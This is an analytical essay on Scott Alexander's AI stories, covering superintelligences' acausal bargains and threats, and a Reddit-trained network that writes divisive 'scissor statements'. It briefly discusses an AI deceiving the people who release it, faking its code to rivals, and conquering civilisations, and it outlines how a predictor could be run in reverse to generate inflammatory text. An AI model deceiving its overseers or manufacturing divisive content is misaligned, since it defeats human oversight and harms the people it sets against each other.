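# Scott Alexander's fiction about artificial intelligence on Slate Star Codex, 2015 to 2018

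## The blog, its author and the stories about AI

Scott Alexander is the pen name of an American psychiatrist and essayist. Between 2015 and 2018, he published a few stories about artificial intelligence on his blog, Slate Star Codex. People still bring up two of them when they argue about AI: "The Demiurge's Older Brother", in which artificial minds bargain with rivals they have never met, and "Sort By Controversial", in which a neural network writes statements that people fight over.

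Alexander first found an audience posting as Yvain on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. He opened Slate Star Codex on 12 February 2013 and wrote there about medicine (especially psychiatry), philosophy, politics and the future. *The Library of Scott Alexandria*, a reading list that another LessWrong user compiled for newcomers, draws on his LessWrong posts, his LiveJournal and the blog. Along with LessWrong, Slate Star Codex became a main gathering place of the rationalist community, a loose movement of people who try to reason better using tools from probability theory and psychology. Many of them worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

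Alexander took the blog down on 23 June 2020. The posts came back in July with comments closed, and on 21 January 2021 he started a successor, Astral Codex Ten, on the newsletter platform Substack. The old site is still online, but he no longer adds to it.

### What he wrote, and when

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* appeared on Slate Star Codex on 21 March 2017 as a repost. In a note, Alexander says he wrote it about five years earlier, so around 2012, for an older website that had since gone down. It may date from 2011, since a copy on gwern.net, the site of the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, has that year and the name Yvain in its file name. Either way, the story is older than Slate Star Codex. The gwern.net copy is headed *2,302,554,979 BC; Galactic Core*. It uses the invented pronoun "ve" for its machines where the repost uses "it", and "Elder Brother" where the repost has "Older Brother",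 but the argument is the same. "Sort By Controversial" was new when it appeared in October 2018.

Those two are the clear cases if fiction means invented characters taking part in invented events. "G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk", from 1 April 2017, fits only partly, because the author and the manuscript are made up but the argument is serious. "The Hour I First Believed", from April 2018, applies the idea of bargaining between minds that never meet to the existence of God, and Alexander argues in his own voice. "Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers", from January 2018, is an ordinary essay replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had argued that the runaway machine Silicon Valley fears is really a portrait of capitalism.

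Alexander wrote little fiction about AI in these years, but plenty of other fiction. LessWrong's *Fiction* page lists at least seven more of his stories dated 2015 to 2017, including "Answer to Job", "The Goddess of Everything Else" and "The Lizard People Of Alpha Draconis 1 Decided To Build An Ansible". None of the seven is chiefly about an artificial mind. His novel *Unsong*, serialised on a separate site, is set in a world that runs on kabbalah.

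### Superintelligence, values and precommitment

Alexander rarely stops to define his terms, because his readers knew them already.

A superintelligence is an artificial mind far more capable than any human at nearly everything. A person playing chess against a good phone program cannot predict its moves, since anyone who could would play just as well, but can predict with some confidence who will win. A superintelligence would have that kind of advantage in persuasion and weapons design too. The network in "Sort By Controversial" is very good at one task, so it is not a superintelligence.

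An agent's values are whatever it tries to bring about. Theorists often write them as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected score. The machine that wakes up at the start of "The Demiurge's Older Brother" exists to raise a variable called A, which is defined in a 3.9-megabyte file. Its intelligence doesn't require it to want anything else. Alexander gives an everyday example in his reply to Chiang: Facebook's employees all know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Much of the worry about AI comes from the possibility that a machine could understand what people value without sharing those values.

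Precommitment means binding oneself in advance to an action, even one that will be against one's interests when the time comes. For example, a shop might announce that it will prosecute every shoplifter. If someone steals a chocolate bar, the lawyer will cost far more than the chocolate, so a manager who thought only about that theft would let it go. The policy works only if thieves believe it beforehand, so a shop known for relenting gets no benefit from announcing it. If thieves believe it firmly enough, the shop seldom has to call the lawyer.

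### "G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk"

Of Alexander's stories that make an argument about AI, "G.K. Chesterton on AI Risk" deals most directly with whether to worry about it at all. Alexander claims in a headnote that a reader who works at an Oxford library has found an unknown manuscript by Chesterton, the English essayist and Christian apologist who died in 1936. The manuscript is a reply to Maciej Ceglowski, a programmer who runs a bookmarking website and who had recently given a talk that called superintelligence "the idea that eats smart people". Alexander's Chesterton credits the theory of dangerous machines to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist who imagined machines evolving past their makers, and calls people who fear AI "Butlerites".

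Ceglowski had said that we should be slow to take AI alarmism seriously because there is something unpleasant about it as a cultural phenomenon. Chesterton answers that Jeremiah's contemporaries no doubt found him unpleasant too. The comparison shows that a disagreeable message can be correct, but it does little to show that the alarmists are right. Jeremiah has a book in the Bible partly because Jerusalem did fall, and prophets of disasters that never came are harder to remember.

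The exchange about genies is better. Ceglowski recommends the outside view, which means setting aside the arguments for a claim and asking how often similar claims have turned out true. He says all-powerful thinking machines resemble a genie from folklore. Chesterton happily agrees, because people now fly higher than any magic carpet and breathe underwater like Abdullah in the *Arabian Nights*. He says it would have been reasonable to doubt the Wright brothers because Leonardo da Vinci had failed to fly, but mad to doubt them because Daedalus had succeeded. I think this argument still works when stated plainly.

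A failed attempt at something is evidence of how hard it is, but a myth about it is mostly evidence that people wanted it, and people have always wanted both possible and impossible things. But the same reasoning defeats Chesterton's further claim that such fairy tales "inevitably come true", since people got aeroplanes and diving gear but not the fountain of youth. A sceptic could also choose a more awkward comparison, such as past predictions of the end of the world, and the only answer to that in the piece is Jeremiah.

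Ceglowski also doubts that a very intelligent machine would devote itself to something stupid. The stock example is an AI that is asked to make paper clips and turns everything within reach into them. "Complex minds are likely to have complex motivations", Ceglowski says. Chesterton argues the reverse, that the dullest man in a country town will milk a cow, pray a rosary and court a girl in one morning, while Alexander the Great only conquered and Newton had only his work. The passage is very funny, but it is weak evidence. Newton gave years to alchemy and biblical chronology, and a few single-minded geniuses cannot refute a claim about what is likely. Humans also inherit much the same drives from one another, so we can learn little from the differences between them about a machine that inherits none. The better answer is that a machine could understand human values without sharing them,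 which Scott Alexander spells out in the reply to Chiang but leaves out here.

Ceglowski describes those who fear AI as rich young men, more at ease with computers than with people, who rank AI above malaria. Chesterton points to Bill Gates, who gave two billion "pounds" to fight malaria, to Holden Karnofsky, whose philanthropic organisation moved sixty million to the same cause, and to a certain doctor, clearly Alexander himself, who gave 7,500. He offers to eat his hat if the hardest-headed critic has done as much. A footnote of 2 April records that Ceglowski does give to charity. The donations Chesterton lists are a fair reply, from a very small sample, to the charge that fear of AI crowds out concern for the poor, but they have no bearing on whether AI would be dangerous.

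Ceglowski warns that if everyone contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains, many people will die of cholera. Chesterton mentions that the same doctor went on a medical mission to Haiti during its cholera epidemic, and argues that sanitation itself came from centuries of apparently useless thought, from Aristotle to Hooke's microscope. Some apparently useless thought does pay off, but Chesterton never discusses how many people and how much money should go into this particular line of it.

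The piece never explains how a machine would gain power or why its makers could not stop it. Alexander rebuts some poor reasons for dismissing the fear of AI but does not make the case for that fear. In the comments he admitted to feeling bad about writing in Chesterton's voice, since the real Chesterton would probably have been "totally against all of this". One reader disagreed and thought the passages on fairy tales and humility were close to what Chesterton believed. Readers of Alexander's reply to Chiang complained of a similar gap. One wrote that Alexander had shown that a likeness between AI and capitalism proves nothing about AI, but had not explained why AI would be dangerous. Alexander answered that he would address an argument about the machines themselves when Chiang made one.

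### Can anyone learn from a story?

By 2017 rationalists had been arguing for a decade about whether stories should influence beliefs about AI. According to LessWrong's entry on *generalization from fictional evidence*, Yudkowsky coined the phrase in a 2003 talk to describe the mistake of drawing conclusions about the world from statements invented to make good fiction. Yudkowsky made the full argument in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, published on 16 October 2007.

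Yudkowsky first complains that fiction favours what sells. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nobody to take its place. That may be far likelier than a war that human heroes win, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky thinks a story corrected for this bias would still be a poor forecast. A forecaster can give 30 per cent to one outcome and 20 to another, but a novelist has to choose one, down to the weapon the hero carries through the door.

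One bit of evidence halves the possibilities, so singling out one detailed scenario takes many bits. Yudkowsky puts the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep humans in capsules, at 100 bits, and reckons that about 98 of them are needed just to make it worth discussing. Someone who opens a conversation about AI by asking whether it will be like *The Matrix* has skipped those 98 bits and is debating only the last two. People can do this without believing the film, because it comes to mind as though it were a historical case from another planet. Yudkowsky once did it himself. When someone cited an unimpressive character from a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence about brain implants, he protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that there was no such person. In *Making History Available* he objects that fiction and reality are not samples from the same distribution.

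Wei Dai, a computer scientist and a regular on LessWrong, replied on 8 January 2010 with "Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight". He accepted that stories supply little evidence but argued that they can supply insights. An insight, in his sense, is often a hypothesis that a person had never considered and that, once considered, deserves a probability well above zero. People need insights because they have limited time and brainpower and miss things, whereas a perfect reasoner would already have worked out every consequence of what it knew. Wei Dai credited another Vinge novel, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, with several ideas that had shaped his life.

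Yudkowsky and Wei Dai disagree less than they appear to, since both think the hard part is identifying the right possibilities to consider. Yudkowsky fears that stories draw attention to the wrong ones, while Wei Dai has found some good ones through stories. Wei Dai also conceded that he had no reliable method for telling an insight from a distraction. One reader replied that in a sane world people would get these possibilities from serious analysis rather than from storytellers. Another recalled that *1984* had seemed to give them a wonderful new perspective, but they later decided that it had mostly made them paranoid.

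The argument continued with Gyrodiot's *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), which argues that readers can learn about themselves from their reactions to an invented catastrophe, because they react with the same brain that will have to make real decisions. LessWrong's *Fiction (Topic)* index has later entries such as "Consume fiction wisely". Yudkowsky never took his own warning as a reason to stop writing stories, and has published a great many.

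A reader who takes Wei Dai's side and treats Alexander's two stories as sources of hypotheses has to test them in different ways. "The Demiurge's Older Brother" is mostly reasoning, so a reader can write out the steps without the characters and check whether each follows from the one before. The central claim of "Sort By Controversial" is that statements with such power over people exist and that a network could learn to write them from a record of votes. This is a factual claim, so the plot can't settle it, and testing it takes real statements and real readers.

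## "The Demiurge's Older Brother": a bargain between superintelligences that have never met

*The Demiurge's Older Brother* opens near the centre of a galaxy more than two billion years ago, where 9-tsiak, a machine built by an alien species to save a dying planet, has just woken up. By the eighth millisecond it can read its databanks and is looking for threats. The universe is 12.8 billion years old, so 9-tsiak reckons it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence. A rival even a few days older would have a lead 9-tsiak could never make up, and would probably want something other than A, the variable 9-tsiak exists to raise. If the two met, the rival would wipe out 9-tsiak.

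9-tsiak can't win such a war, but over thousands of years it could build weapons that leave whole regions of space useless, then offer not to use them in return for some territory. It sees no reason to wait that long before negotiating, so in a sealed-off part of its mind it simulates the rival it most fears and demands terms.

The simulated rival, Older Brother, is frightened too. It is the oldest by stipulation, but it woke up knowing as little as 9-tsiak and spent its first milliseconds negotiating a surrender. It describes two stars a thousand light years apart, each with a civilisation at about the same stage. A superintelligence that wakes at one star can't tell whether it is the first, because news of one at the other star would take a thousand years to arrive. Neither machine knows which is ahead, so both agree that the stronger will protect the weaker's values where that isn't too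 inconvenient. They might do this through a values handshake, in which both adopt a blend of their values, or the stronger might leave the weaker alone in its own star system. 9-tsiak accepts, and promises to compromise with every superintelligence that has made the same promise.

Older Brother then also asks 9-tsiak to spare any civilisation that might one day build Older Brother, because it can't promote its values if it never exists. 9-tsiak objects that nonexistent beings have no leverage. Older Brother answers that, if it does exist, it will destroy any superintelligence that has not promised this. It also forbids radio signals, probes and visible engineering near such civilisations, because a species that saw stars disappear might found a religion and build a machine with different values. 9-tsiak agrees, and the simulation shuts itself down.

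### Bargaining without a channel

Agreeing to protect each other in this way requires acausal trade. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate and have no direct evidence that the other exists. The idea grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that players who know they reason alike should expect to make the same choice, and should therefore cooperate. He called this superrationality.

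In one of Hofstadter's games, twenty strangers can each ask for a billion dollars, but the money is paid only if exactly one of them asks. If they all reason alike and all ask, they get nothing. Their best shared policy is for each to ask with a one-in-twenty chance, which produces exactly one request about 38 per cent of the time. Gary Drescher, who writes on philosophy and AI, extended the idea to agents that can infer each other's choices from similarities in their source code. In acausal trade, the agents need not be similar or want the same things, but each must be able to predict the other. EA Forum's *Acausal trade* credits the LessWrong entry on the idea to Joshua Fox and others in March 2012, so Alexander was writing at about the time that entry appeared.

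When Alexander explains acausal trade elsewhere, he gives each player a perfect simulation of the other's brain. 9-tsiak has never observed its rival and has only a simulation it calls a "generic model", so it has to assume that almost any superintelligence would reason as it does. According to LessWrong's entry, an agent can predict another from general principles if it knows that the other is a powerful optimiser with a certain utility function, but 9-tsiak doesn't know its rival's utility function. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay from early 2026, points out that very different civilisations might not share a theory of how to make decisions, which would make such predictions unreliable. And a promise to cooperate only with others who have promised the same commits 9-tsiak to very little if nobody else has made it.

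The bargain is only partly acausal. According to LessWrong, parties to a truly acausal trade cannot count on retaliation, but 9-tsiak and Older Brother expect to meet someday, and both threaten violence. They agree on terms without contact but would enforce them when they met, and by then each would need proof that the other had really bound itself. A commenter, Eponymous, noted that this requires one AI to show another its source code, and that a cleverer AI might fake it. Another commenter, Naclador, objected that people train neural networks rather than program them, so there is no such code to show. A third replied that a superintelligence might not be just a better version of existing networks. That is possible, but Naclador's description still fits the leading systems of 2026.

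### Parfit's hitchhiker

To defend its last demand, Older Brother tells 9-tsiak to look up Parfit's hitchhiker, a case the philosopher Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night, and he offers the only other driver a large reward to take him home. He can pay only once he gets there, and he cannot lie convincingly. If he always does what is best for himself, he will have no reason to pay once he is safe. The driver can see this and leaves him behind.

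Parfit was showing that people who never act against their own interests can do worse by their own standard. He thought it could be rational for the man to make himself trustworthy, but that paying would still be irrational if judged by self-interest. Many decision theorists around LessWrong go further and say that paying is rational, because the driver's decision depended on it.

Older Brother needs the stronger view. By the time it could punish 9-tsiak, its own makers would have survived, so a war would gain it nothing. It answers that it is an algorithm whose output helps determine whether anything ever runs it. If 9-tsiak can tell that the algorithm would carry out the threat, 9-tsiak will spare the makers. The earlier promise of mutual protection works similarly, since the stronger machine has to give something up after learning that it is stronger.

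Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this way of thinking into functional decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher who refereed their paper for a journal explains why the theory has struggled to win acceptance among academics and why the referee thinks it is wrong. Another critic, in the post *Functional Decision Theory*, subtitled "Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong", disputes the step that Older Brother relies on. An algorithm's output is a mathematical fact, and the critic doubts that anyone can say what the world would be like if a mathematical fact were different.

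### What a guaranteed share is worth

Even if both machines can predict each other perfectly, they might not want the deal. The commenter aphyer pointed out that Alexander seems to assume diminishing returns. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible would rather have a 50.001 per cent chance of the whole universe than be sure of half.

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of being the stronger, the winner takes everything, and a bargain would guarantee the agent a share *s*. If the whole universe is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, fighting is worth *p*. If the agent's utility is linear in resources, meaning that twice as much is twice as good, the bargain is worth *s* and the agent gains only when *s* > *p*. If its utility is the square root of its resources, the bargain is worth √*s* and the agent gains when √*s* > *p*. When *p* and *s* are both 0.5, the linear agent gains nothing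 by bargaining, because both options are worth 0.5. The square-root agent values the bargain at about 0.71 and fighting at 0.5, and would accept any share above 0.25.

People are more like the square-root agent. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) writes that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A linear agent would value the two options equally. A machine might not share our preference.

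A values handshake can persuade the linear agent too. Alexander gives a clearer example in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), where a human-built AI that wants paperclips meets an alien one that wants thumbtacks. If they agree that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they can rewrite themselves as a single machine that values paperclips and thumbtacks 60-40.

An example with even odds shows where the gain comes from. Suppose half the stars have metal better suited to paperclips and half have metal better suited to thumbtacks. Each machine could get 70 per cent of its maximum output from its preferred half and 30 per cent from the other. If they split both halves equally, each gets 50 per cent. A merged machine would use each half for what it suits, giving each side 70 per cent, which even the linear agent prefers.

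Older Brother says that a handshake benefits both sides because most value systems are not diametrically opposed, but that isn't quite enough to guarantee a benefit. If every atom were equally good for paperclips and thumbtacks, the two machines would compete only for atoms, and blending their values would still leave the linear agent at 0.5.

But war is wasteful, which strengthens the case for a deal. If fighting would destroy a tenth of the prize, a linear agent with even odds of winning should expect only 0.45 of the prize from a war. How much the weaker side can demand depends on its weapons. A commenter called Luke Perrin suggested that if the weaker side could wreck 99 per cent of its rival's star systems, the two might split everything evenly, whereas if neither could destroy resources quickly, the weaker side could only enjoy what it had until the rival arrived. Alexander adds that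 two superintelligences might both know who would win, which would make fighting pointless. But *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against concluding that very smart agents would never fight. In hindsight, some deal would have been better for both sides, but the best strategy for an agent that is still uncertain may carry some risk of war.

Eponymous observed that a superintelligence created early in the universe's history can guess that it is older than most rivals it will meet, so it should hold out for more. If its estimates are good enough and it has little aversion to risk, the older machine might get the entire surplus.

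### Killing the younger brother

A commenter called suntzuanime proposed the opposite policy of committing to murder every younger superintelligence and every civilisation that might build one, reasoning that if nobody has murdered you yet, you must be the oldest. Another commenter, Chevron, replied that an older rival might exist whose light hasn't reached you. The reply works, because surviving so far only means that no rival has arrived yet. But it is a much stronger reason to be careful around other superintelligences than to spare a civilisation that hasn't built one.

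Loquat, another commenter, drew that distinction. A machine considering the bargain already exists, and nothing it does can undo its creation. It could make peace with any superintelligence it meets and conquer every civilisation that might produce a new competitor. Loquat called this the "market collusion" theory of AI. These superintelligences would get the full benefit of mutual protection without having to leave any promising planets alone.

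Chevron conceded the point about existence and relied instead on Older Brother's threat to punish anyone who breaks the rule. Loquat answered that a machine that had been conquering civilisations might have far more resources than the machine trying to punish it. A machine that went to war over the rule could be destroyed, and the war would benefit only alien AIs that might later compete with it.

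A defender of Older Brother could say that a machine should choose its policy as though it didn't yet know whether it would exist. In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander discusses a similar case called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks you for $5. If it lands tails, God gives you $1,000,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $5. But before the toss, being someone who would pay is worth nearly half a million dollars on average, so anyone designing an AI then would want it to pay.

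Nobody can choose before the toss that decides whether they exist. The makers of 9-tsiak and Older Brother already exist when they write the code. They have good reasons to build a machine that keeps its bargains, but no obvious reason to insure it against never having been built. Researcher Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series on acausal trade includes a post whose title describes this problem well, "universal utility, or selling non-existence insurance too late".

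### A trade or a threat?

The agreement on mutual protection is a trade if each machine prefers it to having no agreement. The demand to spare other civilisations is a threat, because 9-tsiak would be better off if Older Brother had never made its commitment, and Older Brother would have no reason to fight the war except to influence what 9-tsiak does beforehand. Older Brother more or less admits this when it mentions "a gun pointed straight at your head".

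Threats work only on agents that might give in. If 9-tsiak were known to ignore them, Older Brother would gain nothing by committing to a costly war. A commenter called sidereal wrote, "I don't negotiate with counterfactual terrorists." Older Brother could recast the demand as a trade, in which each machine spares the other's makers because the other would have done the same. But Loquat's objection would apply again, since 9-tsiak's makers have already survived and 9-tsiak would gain nothing from the trade. This is probably the weakest step in the story, and the explanation of the empty sky depends on it, although mutual protection does not.

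### The empty sky

The last scene takes place in 2114, in a heavily forested Pacific Northwest. A man named Alban visits the Demiurge, a sixty-year-old superintelligence, and asks about the Fermi paradox. Given trillions of stars and billions of years, why did no aliens ever colonise the Earth or leave a trace? What happened to them all? "I DID", says the Demiurge. It adds a joke borrowed from the novelist Peter De Vries, that the final proof of God's omnipotence is that he need not exist in order to save us. Older machines spared the Earth because of what a machine built there might someday do to them. Alban walks out under a "fake star", which most likely means that those machines are hiding their engineering behind a false sky.

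For this to work, the aliens have to hide as well as avoid interfering. One commenter, pipsterate, saw no need for them to hide, since a machine could let a civilisation develop without concealing all evidence of itself. Another, Seth, argued that if aliens accidentally inspired a religion, the AI that its followers later built would owe its existence to that interference and have no reason to resent it. The AI that would have resented it would never exist. Every possible history leads to a different set of machines, so it is hard to see why the ones from an undisturbed history should set the rules.

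The radio astronomer John Ball had proposed something similar in 1973. In his zoo hypothesis, advanced civilisations deliberately leave us alone, much as people set aside a wilderness area. The usual objection is that every civilisation would have to comply, since a single defector could reveal the secret. Alexander gives them all a reason to comply, but that reason is Older Brother's threat. Both ideas are hard to test, because we could not tell successfully hidden civilisations from an empty sky.

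There may be no paradox to explain. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that people expect a crowded universe because they multiply single best guesses about very uncertain quantities. If there were an even chance that the galaxy held a million civilisations or none, the average would be half a million, but finding nobody would hardly be surprising. Using ranges instead of single guesses, and accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations so far, they put the chance that we are alone at 53 to 99.6 per cent for the galaxy and 39 to 85 per cent for the observable universe. Those figures also undermine 9-tsiak's first inference, because if civilisations are that rare, a newly built superintelligence has a fair chance of being the first.

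### "The Hour I First Believed"

Alexander took the bargain much further in *The Hour I First Believed*, posted during Passover on 1 April 2018. He joked that April Fools' Day let him speculate about God and still claim to be kidding. He assumes that every logically coherent universe exists, with simpler ones existing "more" in some sense. Superintelligences arise in many of these universes and take over. They can never reach one another, but they can work out what the simplest universes contain, including who rules them.

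These superintelligences could trade favours. One that wants to protect sentient beings might make paperclips out of an uninhabited star, and in return one that wants paperclips might spare a small civilisation. Alexander thinks a single "values handshake", in which they all adopt an average of their values, would be more efficient than countless separate deals. They may also give weaker members extra weight, because any of them could have been the weak one. An agent might pay in the counterfactual mugging for the same reason. The result is a single mind devoted to the total utility of everyone willing to join, which Alexander identifies with the moral law as utilitarians understand it.

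This mind can reward good behaviour in universes it can't reach. Alexander borrows an idea from Armstrong, in which an AI simulates so many copies of a person that the person is probably one of the copies. If the great mind did this at the moment someone died, that person's experience might continue in the simulation. So Alexander arrives at an all-powerful, all-knowing being that cares how people behave and may reward them after death.

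Alexander needs several assumptions that the older story doesn't. 9-tsiak and its rivals share one universe and might really fight, so each has something to fear and something to offer. Superintelligences in separate universes can't attack one another, and a machine that cares only about its own universe would gain nothing from joining. Alexander nevertheless says that joining is always better than staying out. The step to morality is also too quick. An average of what superintelligences want could include a great many paperclips, and it would serve ordinary people only as far as some of the superintelligences cared about them. On the afterlife, the commenter RavenclawPrefect asked whether making an atom-for-atom copy of you on the Moon would instantly leave you half as conscious. Alexander acknowledged at the end that he still had parts to think through.

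### Would a machine spare its makers?

LessWrong lists the repost first among the posts under its acausal trade entry, but the entry doesn't discuss it. LessWrong's *Value Handshakes* is almost entirely a long quotation from *The Hour I First Believed* and doesn't mention the older story, where Alexander had already used the phrase.

Others have developed similar ideas at greater length. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld argues that people should cooperate with distant civilisations that reason as they do, and that all of them should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. Bostrom, who doesn't cite Alexander, imagines a "cosmic host" of powerful beings who might coordinate by modelling one another's choices. He thinks we have moral and practical reasons to build a superintelligence that would respect their norms. *What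 can we say about the cosmic host* replies that a rule is domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with negligible effort.

The bargain does not protect a civilisation from its own superintelligence. Older Brother's rule covers civilisations that might yet build one, and the reason for sparing them disappears once they have. Some later writers have looked for a way to extend the protection. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* argues that even an AI with bad values might keep humans alive if it thought it might someday meet aliens, their AIs or the operators of a simulation. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes sending a message into space that asks aliens to favour AIs that treated their creators well, and promises that we will do the same. A commenter on Alexander's story had already drafted a ruder message, which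 gave alien AIs ten seconds to prove that they would be nice to humans and send chocolate.

Sceptics answer that an AI would pay Parfit's driver to get out of the desert, not out of gratitude, so it has no reason to pay a driver who would have rescued anyone. People who switch on an AI without being able to tell whether it will keep its word are like that driver. An AI would have good reason to let them read its intentions if that were the only way to be released, but even better reason to fool them. People who understood it well enough to rule out deception could probably build an AI that was on their side anyway. Kind aliens might still offer something in return for our survival, but a machine could perhaps satisfy them by keeping scans of human brains to trade.

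## "Sort By Controversial": a network that writes statements people fight over

"Sort By Controversial" appeared on Slate Star Codex on 30 October 2018, labelled "Epistemic status: fiction". The narrator thanks the blog for running his story, which he says the mainstream media would never have believed.

In September 2017 the narrator is working for a small advertising startup that wants to add deep learning because the term attracts investors. The plan, in his account as reprinted by Play Podcasts' *Astral Codex Ten Podcast*, is to train a neural network on Reddit, where users vote posts up or down, to predict how many upvotes a title will get. The company can then run draft advertisements through the network and use whichever scores best. Reddit suits the plan because its votes are simpler than Facebook's many reactions, its separate forums make it possible to target particular groups,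 and anyone can download an archive of 1.7 billion comments to train on.

The staff also run the network in reverse, so that it writes titles instead of judging them. For the politics forum, it writes that Donald Trump is no longer president and that all transgender people are the president. When the staff ask for titles that people will vote down, it writes something like spam.

Controversy sells, so the company trains the network to predict that too. Shiri, a fairly new employee, gets the job but can't make it work, so Brad, the boss, sends the narrator to help. The network has produced plausible scenarios about American politics from the big archive, but when the staff try it on their own company, it seems to write only nonsense. In the lines introducing Matt Arnold's recording of the story, Alexander (2021) has the narrator compare this trial with the Tuskegee syphilis study and Japan's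 testing of bioweapons on Chinese prisoners, except that he and his colleagues experimented on themselves.

The statement on the screen is about how to design the company's software. The narrator thinks it recommends every bad technique at once, in a form nobody could ever fix. Shiri thinks it is obviously right, and more or less what the company is doing already. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, the narrator assumes her English is at fault and explains the words "true" and "false" to her. They ask two senior programmers next door. Blake agrees with the narrator that the statement is stupid, but David, a native English speaker, agrees with Shiri. Soon all four are fighting, and they go to Brad to settle it. The quarrel leads to a firing and escalates until people are trying to destroy those on the other side.

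The network had worked. Its statements, which the story calls scissor statements, seem obviously true to some people and obviously false to others, and turn the two groups against each other. They take effect only when people discuss them, so a list of them is harmless. Later the narrator recognises scenarios like the network's in real disputes, including those over Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who knelt during the national anthem, and Brett Kavanaugh, the Supreme Court nominee accused of committing a sexual assault as a teenager. He decides that someone is releasing scissor statements on purpose, and withdraws to live in the woods with a gun.

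### What Reddit measures

Reddit's published code calculates controversy from two numbers, a post's upvotes and its downvotes. If either is zero, so is the score. Otherwise the formula is:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count ÷ larger count)

A post with 50 votes each way has an exponent of 1 and scores 100. A post with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes has ten times as many votes, but its exponent is one ninth, so it scores only about 2.2. A post with 600 upvotes and 400 downvotes has an exponent of two thirds and also scores 100. In *Sort By Controversial* (2019), a MetaFilter discussion of the story, a statistician called eirias was charmed by this part of the set-up and likened it to modelling the variance instead of the mean.

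A vote doesn't record how strongly anyone feels or why. An even split might come from two furious camps or from a hundred people who were mildly unsure about a joke. The total number of votes is a weak hint of how strongly people feel, since those who don't care tend to scroll past without voting. But if the narrator and Blake had voted against the programming statement, and Shiri and David for it, the post would have scored 4, while two hundred strangers evenly divided over a film poster would score 200.

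So a network that learned to predict this score perfectly would have learned to find even splits among many voters. For the story to work, each side must also find its own answer too obvious to dispute and come to hate people who give the other one. A company that wanted to produce hatred could train on a closer measure, such as the length and abusiveness of the replies, but Alexander's company trains on the score.

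### Running a predictor in reverse

The narrator says that any network that predicts can also generate. A network that recognises dogs, for example, can make pictures of them. By 2018 this was familiar from images such as the DeepDream pictures, which Google engineers had published in 2015. They took a network trained to recognise objects, calculated how a small change to each pixel would alter its response, adjusted the pixels to strengthen that response, and repeated this many times. Dogs and eyes gradually appeared in photographs of clouds.

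Text is harder because words can't be adjusted slightly, for example by making "senator" one per cent more like "judge". A network trained to predict votes also won't necessarily learn what a grammatical sentence looks like. The usual solution is to pair it with a language model, a network trained to predict text, which can therefore also write it. The language model writes a thousand titles, the predictor scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next thousand. Alternatively, the language model can be trained with the predicted score as a reward, so that it gradually shifts towards titles that score well.

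Researchers had tried versions of both by 2018, and there were other ways to steer a model. In 2017 a team at OpenAI trained a network on Amazon reviews, found that one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, and made the network write praise or complaints by fixing that unit's value. The company in the story could have built a network that wrote passable Reddit titles, about as good as the garbled one about Trump.

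The search can go wrong when it pushes the score very high. By 2015, researchers had shown that a network could classify images resembling television static as a particular animal with more than 99 per cent confidence. The search that produced them had found weaknesses in the network instead of pictures of animals. A search for extremely controversial sentences could likewise return strings of words that the predictor scores highly but people find boring.

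The standard remedy is to show the output to people, record how they react, and retrain the network repeatedly. Alexander's network learns from ordinary Reddit arguments without this feedback. None of those arguments was nearly as destructive as the statements it writes, yet its statements break up an office in what seems to be its first serious trial. This jump in destructiveness is the least plausible part of the technical set-up.

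One MetaFilter commenter objected instead that machine learning only remixes its data and so could never produce a new idea. That objection looks weak now that language models write plenty that nobody had written before. The programming statement also didn't need to be very original. The same commenter conceded that a network could assemble it from technical decisions people had argued about on Reddit and within the company.

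### Why the other side looks stupid

LessWrong's entry on *scissors statements* credits the phrase to Alexander but defines it more loosely, as a sentence chosen to start heated arguments because many people disagree sharply about it and care a lot. Any familiar statement about abortion would fit that definition. But people are rarely astonished to meet someone who disagrees with them about abortion, and much of the harm in the story comes from astonishment that anyone could disagree.

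The narrator first supposes that Shiri has misunderstood. David's answer rules that out, and David decides that the narrator and Blake are crappy programmers. By the end, the narrator wonders whether some issue could make a person prefer nuclear war to sharing a planet with the other side. The psychologists Lee Ross and Andrew Ward described a similar pattern in the 1990s and called the outlook behind it naive realism. People who believe they see things as they are tend to assume that anyone who disagrees is uninformed, irrational or biased.

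A photograph of a dress that spread online in February 2015 had some of the same properties. Some people saw the dress as blue and black, which it was, and others saw it as white and gold. The photograph gives few clues about the lighting, and people's visual systems seem to make different assumptions about it and adjust the colours to match. Each side found its answer obvious and could hardly believe the other was serious. A Reddit vote on the colour could have received a very high controversy score.

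Hardly anyone came to hate people who saw the other colours, though, because you can't tell whether someone is competent or decent from the colours they see. By contrast, if the design in the programming statement really is abysmal, a programmer who likes it is bad at the job, and colleagues will have to live with the results. A disagreement seems to lead to hatred only when people judge each other's competence or decency by their answers.

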